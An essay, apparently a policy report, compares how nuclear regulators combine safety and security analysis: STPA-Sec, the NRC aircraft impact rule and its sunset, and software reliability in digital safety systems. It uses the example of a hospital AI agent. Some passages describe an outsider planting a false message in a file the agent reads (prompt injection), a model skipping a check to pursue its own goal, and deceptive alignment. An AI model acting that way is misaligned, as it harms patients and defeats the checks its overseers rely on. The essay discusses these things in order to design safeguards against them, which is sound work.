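In the third row, the agent might delete records too early because the backup failed but its log recorded a success, or because the agent misread the log. An outsider might have hidden a false message that the backup was complete in a file the agent reads (prompt injection). The model might also skip the check deliberately to pursue a goal of its own. The analysts can require the server to refuse the deletion until the backup is complete. This would prevent the harm in all four cases, so they do not need to know how likely each one is.

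Joint analysis improves the safeguard. An analyst who considers only accidents might let the server rely on the backup log, perhaps with a second log in case the first is wrong. But an attacker who can edit one log can probably edit both. Analysts who consider both accidents and attacks might therefore require a separate program to restore the backup on another machine and compare it with the original, and deny the agent permission to alter that program.

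STPA-Sec still leaves a regulator with difficult decisions. A hospital administrator could probably alter the checking program, and so could a skilled intruder with the administrator's password, but the method does not specify which of them the hospital must be able to stop. It uses no probabilities, so it avoids the dispute over whether a digital safety system has a meaningful failure rate, but it also does not rank the dangers it finds or define when analysts have found enough. It suits harmful commands better than theft, since a thief can copy the records while the equipment works normally. There is little evidence on whether one joint analysis finds more real problems than two good separate ones.

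### The case for two analyses

An accident analysis gets better when outsiders can read it. The Lewis group could criticise the uncertainty estimates in the Reactor Safety Study because the NRC had published them. An attack analysis published in the same detail would show a saboteur which room to enter. If an applicant combined the two, the regulator would have to either publish the weak points or restrict the whole document, which would prevent independent engineers from reading the accident analysis. INSAG-24 itself accepts that safety and security may need different ways of managing information and involving outsiders.

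The evidence used to assess accidents and attacks also differs. Reliability engineers work from test results and operating records, while security specialists use intelligence reports and mock attacks. Few people are good at both. A combined team led by reactor engineers might treat a year without incidents as proof of good security, and a team led by security specialists might spend its time on elaborate attack scenarios and neglect ordinary faults such as a rusting valve.

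Brown and Cox warn that attackers can respond to published probabilities. Attackers can also respond to published descriptions of attacks, since publishing a weakness in the cable room may lead someone to target it. An attack analysis can therefore go out of date much sooner than an accident analysis. The NRC can revise its secret description of the attackers without a public rulemaking. If that description were part of a single licensing analysis, the agency might have to reopen the analysis whenever attackers learned something new, or leave an outdated attack section beside accident calculations that were still sound.

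These are strong reasons to keep some of the work apart. But the argument from secrecy applies to publication, and a single team could write both a public and a restricted version. The public would have to take part of the result on trust, as the opponents of spent-fuel storage at Diablo Canyon did. The argument from adaptation applies mainly to the last step of STPA-Sec. When attackers invent a new trick, the hospital's unacceptable losses and dangerous states stay the same, and so do most of the harmful commands. Specialists could share that part of the analysis, then study separately how an attacker might cause each command and update that work more often.

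### How American and British regulators divide the work

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has regulated both nuclear safety and nuclear security as an independent body since 2014. An operator needs a nuclear site licence, whose conditions require it to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. Under separate regulations from 2003, the operator also needs ONR's approval for a security plan. ONR's inspectors use one set of published principles to judge safety and another, introduced in 2017, to judge security. Both sets leave the operator considerable freedom over methods.

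The NRC also regulates both safety and security, but until this year it had a separate Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which handled security policy and relations with the intelligence agencies. The commissioners reviewed a reorganisation of the agency at an October meeting, about 100 days after it began, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026). The office that licenses operating reactors is taking over most of the security office's work and will have a division for security programmes, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). Security inspections go to a new office under a chief reactor inspector, according to the NRC. The agency's main division is thus becoming the one between licensing and inspection, with safety and security staff on both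 sides.

In November, however, the agency narrowed the work of its outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and described threat assessment and physical security as unrelated or merely tangential to a facility's safety, The Vanguard USA reported. That is difficult to reconcile with section 73.58, which exists because security changes can affect safety.

New reactors may bring the two analyses closer together. Under Part 53, a voluntary licensing route the Commission approved in March 2026, PRA is central to both security planning and the classification of safety equipment, according to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*. The NRC also expects designers to consider security and safety together from the start, which the designers of existing American reactors did not do. But putting both subjects in one agency has not by itself produced a combined analysis in either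 country.

### The debate about AI

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that people who manage AI risk should take account of both perspectives. They associate safety broadly with preventing an AI system from harming the world, and security with protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Jailbreaks involve both, because an outsider manipulates the model into helping to harm someone else. Qi and colleagues complained that the two research communities had developed separately and used the same words differently. A regulator could take account of both perspectives without merging its safety and security reviews.

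Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has focused on what such an analysis would have to contain. In 2022 she and colleagues from OpenAI published a hazard analysis framework for models that write code, such as OpenAI's Codex. It included social, political and economic harms as well as technical ones. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argued that AI developers used established safety terms too loosely, and she proposed borrowing from automated driving the "operational design domain", a statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the hospital's agent, it might cover one server, a list of permitted commands and the staff who may give it tasks. An analyst can examine an agent defined this way much more thoroughly than one described only as "an agent that runs code".

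In a 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and some AI safety organisations of redefining safety by replacing established methods with vague alternatives. They argued that this had lowered the standards for military AI. A regulator that combined safety and security under a new heading such as "AI risk" would have to keep the stricter requirements of each field.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already covers the two subjects together. It is voluntary and meant for developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs it writes one framework for both subjects and one report on each model. The developer must consider four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The chapter still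 separates safety measures from security measures. Safety measures must withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks, so the code treats a jailbreak as a safety problem even though a person causes it deliberately. Security measures protect the model itself, mainly from theft, and the developer must state which attackers they are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing.

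A safety case can also cover several causes of harm with one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case with the objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. Its main argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm even if it tries. If that is true, it matters little whether a criminal, a careless user or the model itself is behind the attempt. For models with more dangerous abilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Evidence that safeguards stop criminals does not show what the model would do on its own, so a single argument tends to stop covering every cause as models become more capable.

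In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. They note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite attempts to combine them, and that the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases justify a finished model at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it did not crash during tests.

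Yet the example Feakins and colleagues offer is a joint analysis. Its top claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Under it are two hazards: the model's CBRN abilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For both hazards, the developer must show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. This organises the evidence well. But when they show how a developer might reduce the CBRN risk, they cover the training data and two kinds of safety training without specifying who is trying to get round these measures. A reviewer would need to know that before deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

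### What a single licence review would require

Suppose that a licensing body wanted one review of the hospital's agent. The developer could already satisfy a safety reviewer with data on mistakes and a security reviewer with the results of mock attacks. A unified review would require several further things:

- One list of dangerous states, with every known cause recorded against each. If the safety team found that the agent could delete current prescriptions, the security team would have to look for ways to make it do so.
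- Scenarios that combine causes. An attacker might wait until the backup program fails by chance, or hide a false message during an outage, when engineers approve commands in a hurry.
- One check before every significant change, similar to section 73.58. For an AI system, this would include retraining, new tools and wider permissions as well as changes to the safeguards.
- Someone with the authority to settle conflicts. If only two managers can shut the agent down, an intruder will find it hard to disable the hospital's system, but a night-shift engineer who sees it deleting records will have to wake one of them.
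- Reviewers who can see all the evidence, including the secret parts, and a public version detailed enough for outsiders to check the rest.

The reviewers could accept a failure rate for the backup disk and the results of a mock attack on the checking program without converting them to a common unit, provided that both concerned the same dangerous state. They would still have to specify the attacker. A unified review would probably take more effort at the start, because two groups of specialists would have to agree on the list of dangerous states before either could finish its own work.

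## Attacks beyond the defined threat and the aircraft impact rule

An airliner that hits a reactor does the same damage whether the pilot lost control or aimed at it, but the NRC treats accidental and deliberate crashes differently. Under its Standard Review Plan, the manual its reviewers follow, an applicant can leave accidental crashes out of the design if the chance that one causes a serious release of radioactive material is below about one in ten million per year. There is no agreed probability for deliberate crashes, and in 2009 the NRC told designers of new reactors to assume that one happens and show that the plant can withstand it.

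An applicant can roughly estimate the accident risk from flight records. In a hypothetical example, 50,000 airliners a year fly along a 10-mile-wide route over a plant, and an airliner crashes on average once in 2.5 billion miles. Each square mile under the route then has one crash in 500,000 years. If the plant occupies 0.02 square miles, an airliner hits it once in 25 million years, and the applicant can ignore the possibility. With three times as many flights, an airliner would hit the plant about once in 8 million years, and the applicant could no longer dismiss the crash on its frequency alone.

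This calculation does not work for a hijacking, because a hijacker can leave the route and steer for the plant. The risk then depends mainly on how often somebody tries and succeeds, and very little on the number of flights overhead or the size of the buildings.

The 2009 rule changed the NRC's approach. In the Private Fuel Storage case in 2002, the NRC had rejected Utah's request for a similar analysis, partly because a worst case has no natural limit. The rule avoids that problem by specifying the aircraft and how it hits the plant, much as older rules specify the size of the broken pipe.

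### Why the crash is outside the design-basis threat

The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), the notice that introduced the rule, gives two reasons for leaving air attacks out of the design-basis threat. The first is that private guards with legal weapons could not reasonably stop an airliner. The second is that such an attack is "in the nature of" one by an enemy of the United States, and plant owners do not have to defend against enemy attacks. The first reason is more convincing, because the agency otherwise defines the threat by attackers' abilities rather than their identity.

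Both reasons concern stopping the aircraft, which the NRC (2009) described in a news release as the federal government's responsibility. A designer cannot stop an airliner but can decide how thick to make the walls and how far apart to put the pumps. The NRC therefore classed the crash as a beyond-design-basis event and required applicants to plan for its effects. Some commenters argued that the exemption for enemy attacks left the agency without legal authority to do even this, but the agency kept the requirement.

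The classification made the rule less demanding. Equipment added only to cope with the crash need not meet the special quality standards for safety equipment, and designers can use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones required for design-basis accidents. The NRC also described the rule as an enhancement not necessary for adequate protection of the public. This mattered because the agency may consider cost when it requires more than adequate protection.

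A regulator could require something similar of the developer of the hospital's AI agent. Few hospitals could keep out a foreign intelligence service, but the developer could assume that one controls the agent for an hour and show that staff could restore every current prescription afterwards.

### Loss of large areas at existing plants

The NRC did not apply the 2009 rule to reactors that were already running. In February 2002 it had ordered their owners to develop ways to maintain or restore core cooling, containment and spent-fuel cooling after losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion from any cause. If an airliner destroyed the building housing both pumps at the two-pump plant, for example, the owner would need another way to get water to the core, perhaps a portable pump stored elsewhere on the site.

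The order, usually known by its item number, B.5.b, specifies the damage that plants must prepare for but not the attacker. An owner can prepare for the loss of a building without knowing whether an aircraft or a truck bomb destroyed it, or how often either happens. The NRC added the requirement to its regulations in March 2009 and moved it to section 50.155 in 2019. The NRC considers the requirement necessary for adequate protection, so new plants must meet it too.

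After September 2001, the NRC studied the effects of airliner crashes at a limited number of plants, with help from several national laboratories. It concluded that the existing designs, together with the new procedures, protected the public adequately. Some commenters wanted the 2009 rule to cover every operating reactor. The NRC declined, comparing its decision to its 1985 policy on severe accidents, which asked for better performance from new designs without requiring changes at old plants. Moving a pump is also much cheaper at the design stage than after the plant is built.

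### What designers have to show

The rule covers applicants for new construction permits and the operating licences that follow them, for standard design approvals, and for combined licences to build and operate a plant. An applicant that uses a design already approved under the rule does not have to repeat the work. The NRC had approved four designs before the rule existed, and it decided that any new plant based on them must also comply. To do this, it exempted itself from its own promise not to reopen approved designs, a step it called "highly exceptional".

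Of the 32 comment letters on the draft rule, 31 favoured requiring an aircraft impact assessment, though none endorsed the draft exactly as written. The NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, called the rule a "common sense approach", according to *NRC Issues Final Rule On Aircraft Impact Assessment For New Units* (Dalton, 2009).

Designers must assume an impact by a large commercial aircraft of the kind used for long domestic flights, with a typical fuel load. The assumed speed and angle reflect how well experienced and inexperienced pilots can control such an aircraft close to the ground. The exact figures are secret, including a curve of the force on the building over time. The NRC chose them after considering the aircraft used on September 11, the types that fly in American airspace, and information from other agencies and foreign governments.

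The NRC deliberately did not link these figures to threat assessments or to changes in aircraft design, and only the commissioners can approve a revision. Designers can therefore work to stable figures, whereas a plant owner's guards must prepare for whatever the latest secret threat document describes. However, the assumed aircraft could become outdated.

Most designers follow NEI 07-13, a method that the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote and the NRC endorsed in Regulatory Guide 1.217. For each place the aircraft could strike, the analyst estimates three kinds of damage: walls that break, equipment that fails from shock and vibration, and fire from the aircraft's fuel. The analyst then assumes everything in the damaged area is lost and checks whether the remaining equipment can perform the required functions.

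At the two-pump plant, an aircraft might break through the north wall and destroy the normal cooling system and pump A. Pump B is in a separate room, but burning fuel could spread through a doorway and destroy it too. The designer could fit a door that withstands the fire and the pressure, or put pump B on the south side of the building. Either change could protect the core, and the designer would not need to know how likely the crash was.

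The plant has to pass two tests:

- The core stays cooled, or the containment building stays intact.
- The spent fuel stays cooled, or the pool that holds it stays intact.

A design can therefore pass even if the core melts, as long as the containment holds, but it fails if the spent fuel overheats in a damaged pool, whether or not the core melts.

The draft rule required designers only to avoid or reduce the effects of a crash "to the extent practicable", which would have been hard to enforce. The NRC considered adding a limit on the radiation dose to the public. Industry groups objected that such limits are meant for design-basis accidents, and the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed the two tests that the NRC adopted.

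Designs must also depend less on operator action than existing plants do, since operators may not be able to reach a valve in a burning plant. Designers do not have to minimize operator action, because a change that helps after a crash could cause problems in a different accident.

The NRC cannot insist on pessimistic assumptions in the analysis, or reject an acceptable method because a more accurate one exists. Applicants submit a description of the protective features and how they meet the tests, but keep the full assessment in their own files, where NRC inspectors can examine it. Opponents of a plant cannot challenge the quality of the assessment at a licensing hearing. These limits make sense for an event that has no agreed frequency, since opponents and applicants could argue for years about how pessimistic to be. But they leave outsiders with little way to tell how good the assessments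 are.

### What the rule cost

In 2009 the NRC estimated that a typical applicant would spend about $415,000. Nearly all of this was for two years of one person's work on the aircraft impact assessment and the resulting design changes. The rest was for a programme to protect secret information and a $1,200 safe. The estimated total cost to industry and the agency over 20 years was $4.9 million to $6 million, depending on the discount rate. The agency did not quantify the benefits, but said the main one was better knowledge of how a plant would respond to an impact. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis, Regulatory Guide 1.217*, the agency did not revisit these figures when it issued its guidance on the method.

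The estimate was probably too low for any design that needed substantial rebuilding, because it included little for extra concrete and steel. Critics point to the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Reason's *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule* (2026), an opinion article, cites Rod Adams, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in nuclear energy. Adams reported that the rule led to three new versions of the design, numerous structural changes and more than two years of work before the NRC let the project go ahead.

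Vogtle finished seven years late and more than $15 billion over budget, and the article says the rule played a major role. It does not show how much of the delay or overspending the rule caused, and Adams himself thought it difficult, if not impossible, to put a price on the rule's effect. The article is less persuasive when it puts the rule's benefits at "none". It relies on the NRC's statement that the rule was not needed for adequate protection, but that means only that the rule went beyond the legal minimum, and the NRC expected the rule to make new plants sturdier.

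### The plan to end the rule

In April 2025 an executive order told the NRC and other energy agencies to put expiry dates on many of their regulations. On 3 December the NRC published *The Sunset Rule* (2025), which would take effect on 8 January 2026 unless the agency received significant objections by 2 January. Most of the regulations it selected were obsolete or unused, but it also included the aircraft impact rule, which was neither. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025), the agency said it had never quantified the rule's benefits and now thought they would not justify the cost for future reactors.

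The NRC received objections it considered significant from three private citizens, the states of Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity, an academic group. It withdrew the aircraft part of the plan in January, then went ahead with it in April. Under the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the aircraft requirement lapses on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, by up to five years at a time. The agency has promised to do a full cost-benefit analysis and take public comment before it removes the requirement. The requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Aircraft impact assessment*.

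Much of the dispute is about whether other rules already serve the same purpose as the 2009 aircraft impact rule. The NRC points to section 50.155, which requires plants to prepare for the loss of large areas. The objectors replied that this section covers the response after a crash and does not affect the plant's design. The NRC conceded that the two rules have "slightly different objectives". The difference seems more than slight, since the 2009 rule was meant to reduce the plant's dependence on that kind of emergency response.

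The NRC also notes that applicants must still assess aircraft hazards when they choose a site. But that assessment concerns accidents, and applicants can dismiss those that are rare enough. A plant far from busy flight paths could therefore satisfy the siting rules without anyone examining what a hijacked airliner would do to it.

The NRC's other example is Part 53, the new licensing route, which requires a comprehensive risk assessment but has no aircraft requirement. The NRC expects applicants under Part 53 to consider the damage that a deliberate aircraft crash could cause. But a risk assessment that selected events by frequency would need a frequency for deliberate crashes, which nobody has.

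The NRC says its old assumptions about cost no longer hold. In 2009 it expected no applications for construction permits for 20 years, but it has since received several. It also had in mind large reactors whose thick containment buildings already gave good protection. Many new designs are smaller and may have no such building, so protecting them against an airliner could cost much more. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor licensing office, said in Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) that with so many new reactors one has to look at the rule's "cumulative effect", and that the benefit no longer outweighs the cost.

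The number of applications is a weak argument by itself, because protecting twice as many reactors would bring roughly twice the benefit as well as twice the cost. The lack of a thick containment is a better reason to expect high costs, but it may also mean that a crash would do more damage. The NRC answers that the new designs are smaller targets and that many could release much less radioactive material. If that is true of a particular design, its developer should be able to show it.

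Finally, the NRC argues that better airport security and stronger cockpit doors since 2009 have made the attack "significantly less likely". The agency had told Utah that nobody could estimate such likelihoods, but the two positions can be consistent, because judging that a risk has fallen does not require an exact figure. The dates are a bigger problem, because the NRC knew about both improvements when it wrote the rule. The commissioners had already cited better airport security in the Utah case, and American airlines had to fit reinforced cockpit doors by 2003. A locked cockpit door can also protect an attacker who is already inside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

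If the rule lapses, plants that complied with it will keep their protective features at first. Their owners could later change those features under the ordinary procedure for plant modifications, which requires a safety evaluation but would no longer require them to consider whether the plant would still pass the two aircraft tests.

### Evidence for a rule without a frequency

A regulator can apply the same break-even test as the plant owner deciding whether to buy a stronger door. Suppose protection against aircraft impact adds $50 million to the price of a reactor that will run for 60 years. Without it, an airliner strike has an even chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and with it the plant survives. The protection saves $50 billion per strike on average, so it is worth buying if the chance of a strike over the plant's life is above one in 1,000, or about one in 60,000 per year (ignoring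 discounting). For a fleet of 100 such reactors, the break-even rate is one strike in 600 years.

Whether terrorists would manage this more than once in 600 years is a matter of judgement, and that threshold depends heavily on cost. If the only cost were the $415,000 the NRC estimated in 2009, the protection would be worth buying even if the chance of a strike were one in 7 million per year. In both cases, the benefit would be smaller if attackers switched to an older plant.

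Better evidence on the costs and the damage already exists or would be fairly easy to collect. The NRC has inspected companies' assessments, as its *Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspections* page describes, and could publish how many designs needed changes and what those changes cost without revealing where any plant is weak. If nearly every design passed unaltered, the rule has achieved little beyond paperwork. If several failed until their designers moved equipment or strengthened walls, the claim that other rules are enough looks doubtful. The agency could test that claim directly by checking whether a new design that meets all the other rules also passes the two aircraft tests.

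For small reactors, the most useful evidence would be an estimate of the release after a crash. A design that could not exceed the dose limits even if an airliner destroyed the building would have a good case for an exemption from the aircraft rule. The NRC could exempt such designs and keep the rule for the rest. It has proposed something similar in its June 2026 security rule, for plants that the defined attackers could not turn into a hazard.

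The agency would learn very little from the fact that nobody has flown a hijacked airliner into a reactor since 2001, because nobody had done so before then either. A fall in hijackings is more informative, though the agency could infer little from it about pilots who deliberately crash their own aircraft.

Because the evidence is so thin, much depends on who has to produce it. In 2009 the NRC considered an unquantified benefit sufficient reason to adopt the rule, but in 2025 it cited the lack of quantification as a reason to let the rule expire. Under the April 2026 version, the requirement ends automatically unless the agency finds grounds to extend it, so supporters now have to make the case for an extension. The assessments that might help them remain in the companies' files.

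## Can software failure be given a probability when an attacker may trigger it?

The NRC told designers of new reactors to assume an airliner crash because nobody could say how often one would happen. It treats software faults in reactor safety systems in a similar way, even when no attacker is involved. Older plants start their emergency pumps with relays and analog circuits, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Owners are replacing these with digital instrumentation and control systems, the computers and sensors that monitor and run a plant. These systems depend on software, which, unlike their hardware, does not wear out.

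### Faults and inputs

A program contains its faults from the day somebody installs it. It fails when an input reaches one of them, such as a combination of sensor readings that the programmer did not foresee. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program is in this sense either correct or incorrect, and that the randomness in its failures comes from the inputs. If each input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is

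1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

*p* depends on both the program's faults and the inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

Suppose that pump A's controller at the two-pump plant has a fault and does not start the pump for one combination of pressure, temperature and water level out of 10 million. If every combination is equally likely in an emergency, the fault will stop the pump from starting in about one emergency in 10 million. An attacker who knows the combination and can alter the readings can make the controller fail every time, although the program has not changed. If he cannot alter the readings, he has to wait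 for the combination to occur by chance. The probability of failure therefore depends on what the attacker knows and what he can alter.

An attacker who can replace the program does not need to find a fault in it. Once the attacker replaces it, a long record of reliable operation is evidence only about the old program, which the controller no longer runs.

### The test time for very high reliability

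Regulators of civil aircraft commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical systems. Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to confirm something close to this by testing. They took a flight-control system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be

10 hours ÷ 0.000000001 = 10 billion hours,

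or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a reliable estimate would need more than one failure.

A test without any failures is less reassuring than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run perfectly for *t*₀ hours. The observer should give it a probability of

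*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have watched a billion already.

Repairing each fault as it appears improves the program, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Extrapolating from an experiment with six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years just to find the last fault that must be removed to reach the flight-control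 target.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. An owner worried only about accidents could reasonably leave such a fault unfixed. But an attacker who finds it by studying the code may be able to trigger it the same day.

Testing is more practical for many reactor safety systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers can state their reliability as a probability of failure per demand. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 simulated demands in a row without a failure. At one minute each, that takes three weeks. Butler and Finelli found that 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month meets even their very strict target, if each test took a tenth of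 a second. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to check every answer.

The simulated demands must also resemble the real ones. Engineers can choose pipe break sizes, water temperatures and levels of sensor noise roughly as often as they expect them to occur. They have no such way to sample an attacker's inputs, because the attacker may deliberately choose one they did not test. Hostile testing can find such inputs, but 30,000 failed attempts by one team do not show that a better team would fail 9,999 times in 10,000.

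Other evidence can add to testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should still expect about a one-in-12 chance of failure in the next. A mathematical proof can do more because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including hostile ones. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings. If that description rules out changes to the controller's memory, the proof does not cover an attacker who can make them.

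### The beta factor and identical software

The earlier calculation for the two-pump plant left out common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both pumps, such as a technician filling them with the wrong oil. Analysts often model these failures with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

In that calculation, each pump failed once in 1,000 demands, and both failed together once in a million. Now suppose that the beta factor is 0.05. For each pump, 5% of the failure probability comes from causes that also disable the other, and 95% comes from causes that do not. The probability that both fail is

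(0.95 × 0.001)² + (0.05 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000009 + 0.00005 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 51 in a million. With a loss of normal cooling once in 100 years, core damage from this path now happens about once in 2 million years instead of once in 100 million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared causes. A third identical pump would reduce the 51 to about 50, if every shared cause disabled all three. In the independent case, it would have cut the risk a thousandfold.

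For pumps, analysts can estimate the beta factor from maintenance and operating records. Redundancy is much less effective for identical software, because every copy contains the same faults. If the copies also receive the same inputs, they will normally fail together, so the beta factor for software faults is close to one.

Suppose that software faults cause one-tenth of each pump's failures, or one failure in 10,000 demands. If both controllers run the same program and receive the same readings, these faults add about 100 joint failures per million demands, roughly twice the total of 51 in the previous calculation. Small differences in timing or sensor readings might sometimes keep one pump working. Zhang, Bao and colleagues write in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that existing analyses have concentrated on hardware, although most redundant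 designs use similar software or digital platforms.

One remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task, but those programs can still fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later helped to develop STPA-Sec, tested the approach with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together on only about one input in 2 million. Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than independence would produce.

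Separately written programs can fail on the same input partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, and a program by a different team is more likely than usual to fail on it too. An attacker who looks for unusual combinations of readings is therefore searching where the two programs are most likely to share a weakness.

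Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider the evidence clear that diversity can bring some improvement over a single version. How much it helps a particular safety system is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would most likely find no joint failure.

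### What the NRC requires of digital safety systems

American regulators worried about common-cause failures in reactor protection systems well before those systems contained much software. A safety system could pass the single-failure criterion and still have the same fault in every channel. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the manual its reviewers use for digital systems, traces the concern to 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for common-cause failures.

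The NRC's commissioners set the basic policy for digital systems in July 1993, in a decision known as SRM-SECY-93-087. They told each applicant to assess its plant's defence in depth and diversity, and to consider a common-cause failure during every event in the accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse way to perform either that function or a different one that would protect the plant. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that the same fault was unlikely to disable.

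At the two-pump plant, the analyst would start with a loss of normal cooling and assume that faulty software prevents both pumps from starting. If the core would then overheat, the owner must add a different way to cool it, perhaps a relay circuit that starts pump B. An operator with a separate switch might also be enough, if there is time to use it. The owner does not have to estimate how often the software fails.

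The agency classed these software failures as beyond-design-basis events and relaxed the assumptions and quality standards for the backup. It later did the same for the airliner crash.

By 2022, the NRC's staff thought the policy was too rigid because it required a diverse backup even when a software failure would add very little risk. In the NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), they asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk analysis to show that a backup was unnecessary. The staff wrote that experience was "insufficient to establish confidence" in estimates of how often digital common-cause failures happen, so they would not accept an argument that good design had made a failure in an important safety system improbable. Applicants could instead use a bounding value, a deliberately pessimistic probability, and show that the added risk was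 still small.

Suppose identical software matters only after a particular valve fails, which happens once in 100,000 years. The analyst cannot estimate the chance that the software then fails but can justify an upper limit of one in 100. The software fault would then lead to core damage at most once in 10 million years, so the owner might not need a backup.

The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023 in SRM-SECY-22-0076. According to the NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), an applicant must now show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate each postulated failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. Otherwise, it must still provide a diverse backup. The Nuclear Energy Institute had also asked for a risk-based approach to the separate displays and controls in the control room. The staff considered that impractical, but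 the commissioners' final version lets an applicant propose an alternative if its design is comparably safe.

The reviewers' manual, updated in May 2024, applies these rules. It recommends a more rigorous assessment for a system that shuts down the reactor than for one that cools the control room. Reviewers also check whether a fault could make equipment act when it should not, for example by opening a valve during normal operation. They may consider a numerical score for how different two systems are, but they may not rely on it alone, because nobody has benchmarked the scoring method.

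Failure data are improving slowly. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still lists common-cause failure and robust reliability estimates as challenges. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, July 2026) gives limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures among the reasons for these difficulties. More years of operation would help estimate how often plant conditions trigger faults by chance, but would not give a rate for the faults that an attacker might look for.

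### The separate rule for cyberattacks

The digital safety policy covers unintentional design defects. The NRC deals with deliberate attacks in section 73.54 of its regulations, adopted in March 2009. Owners must protect their digital systems against cyberattacks up to and including the design-basis threat. This includes systems for safety, security and emergency response, as well as supporting equipment whose compromise could harm those functions.

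The NRC published Regulatory Guide 5.71 in 2010 to describe one way to comply, and revised it in 2023. An owner who follows it would take three main steps:

1. Identify the critical digital assets, which are the devices and programs that perform or support the protected functions. At the two-pump plant, these would include both pump controllers and probably the laptop that technicians use to update them.
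2. Place the assets in security levels and restrict communication between them. The safety systems belong at the highest level. They can send data outwards, to an office computer for example, but a one-way device stops anything from coming back.
3. Apply a long list of security controls to each asset, covering matters such as passwords, portable drives, monitoring and staff training. An owner can use an alternative control that protects equally well, or omit a control if the attack it prevents is impossible.

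The owner must also be able to detect an attack, limit the damage and recover.

The safety and security rules overlap in a few places. Reviewers of a digital safety system look for electronic paths that could give outsiders access to it, and they accept a one-way device as protection. But when an applicant describes cybersecurity features, the reviewers check only that the features do not make the safety system less reliable. They leave the features' effectiveness against attackers to the security programme.

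### Davis-Besse and Stuxnet

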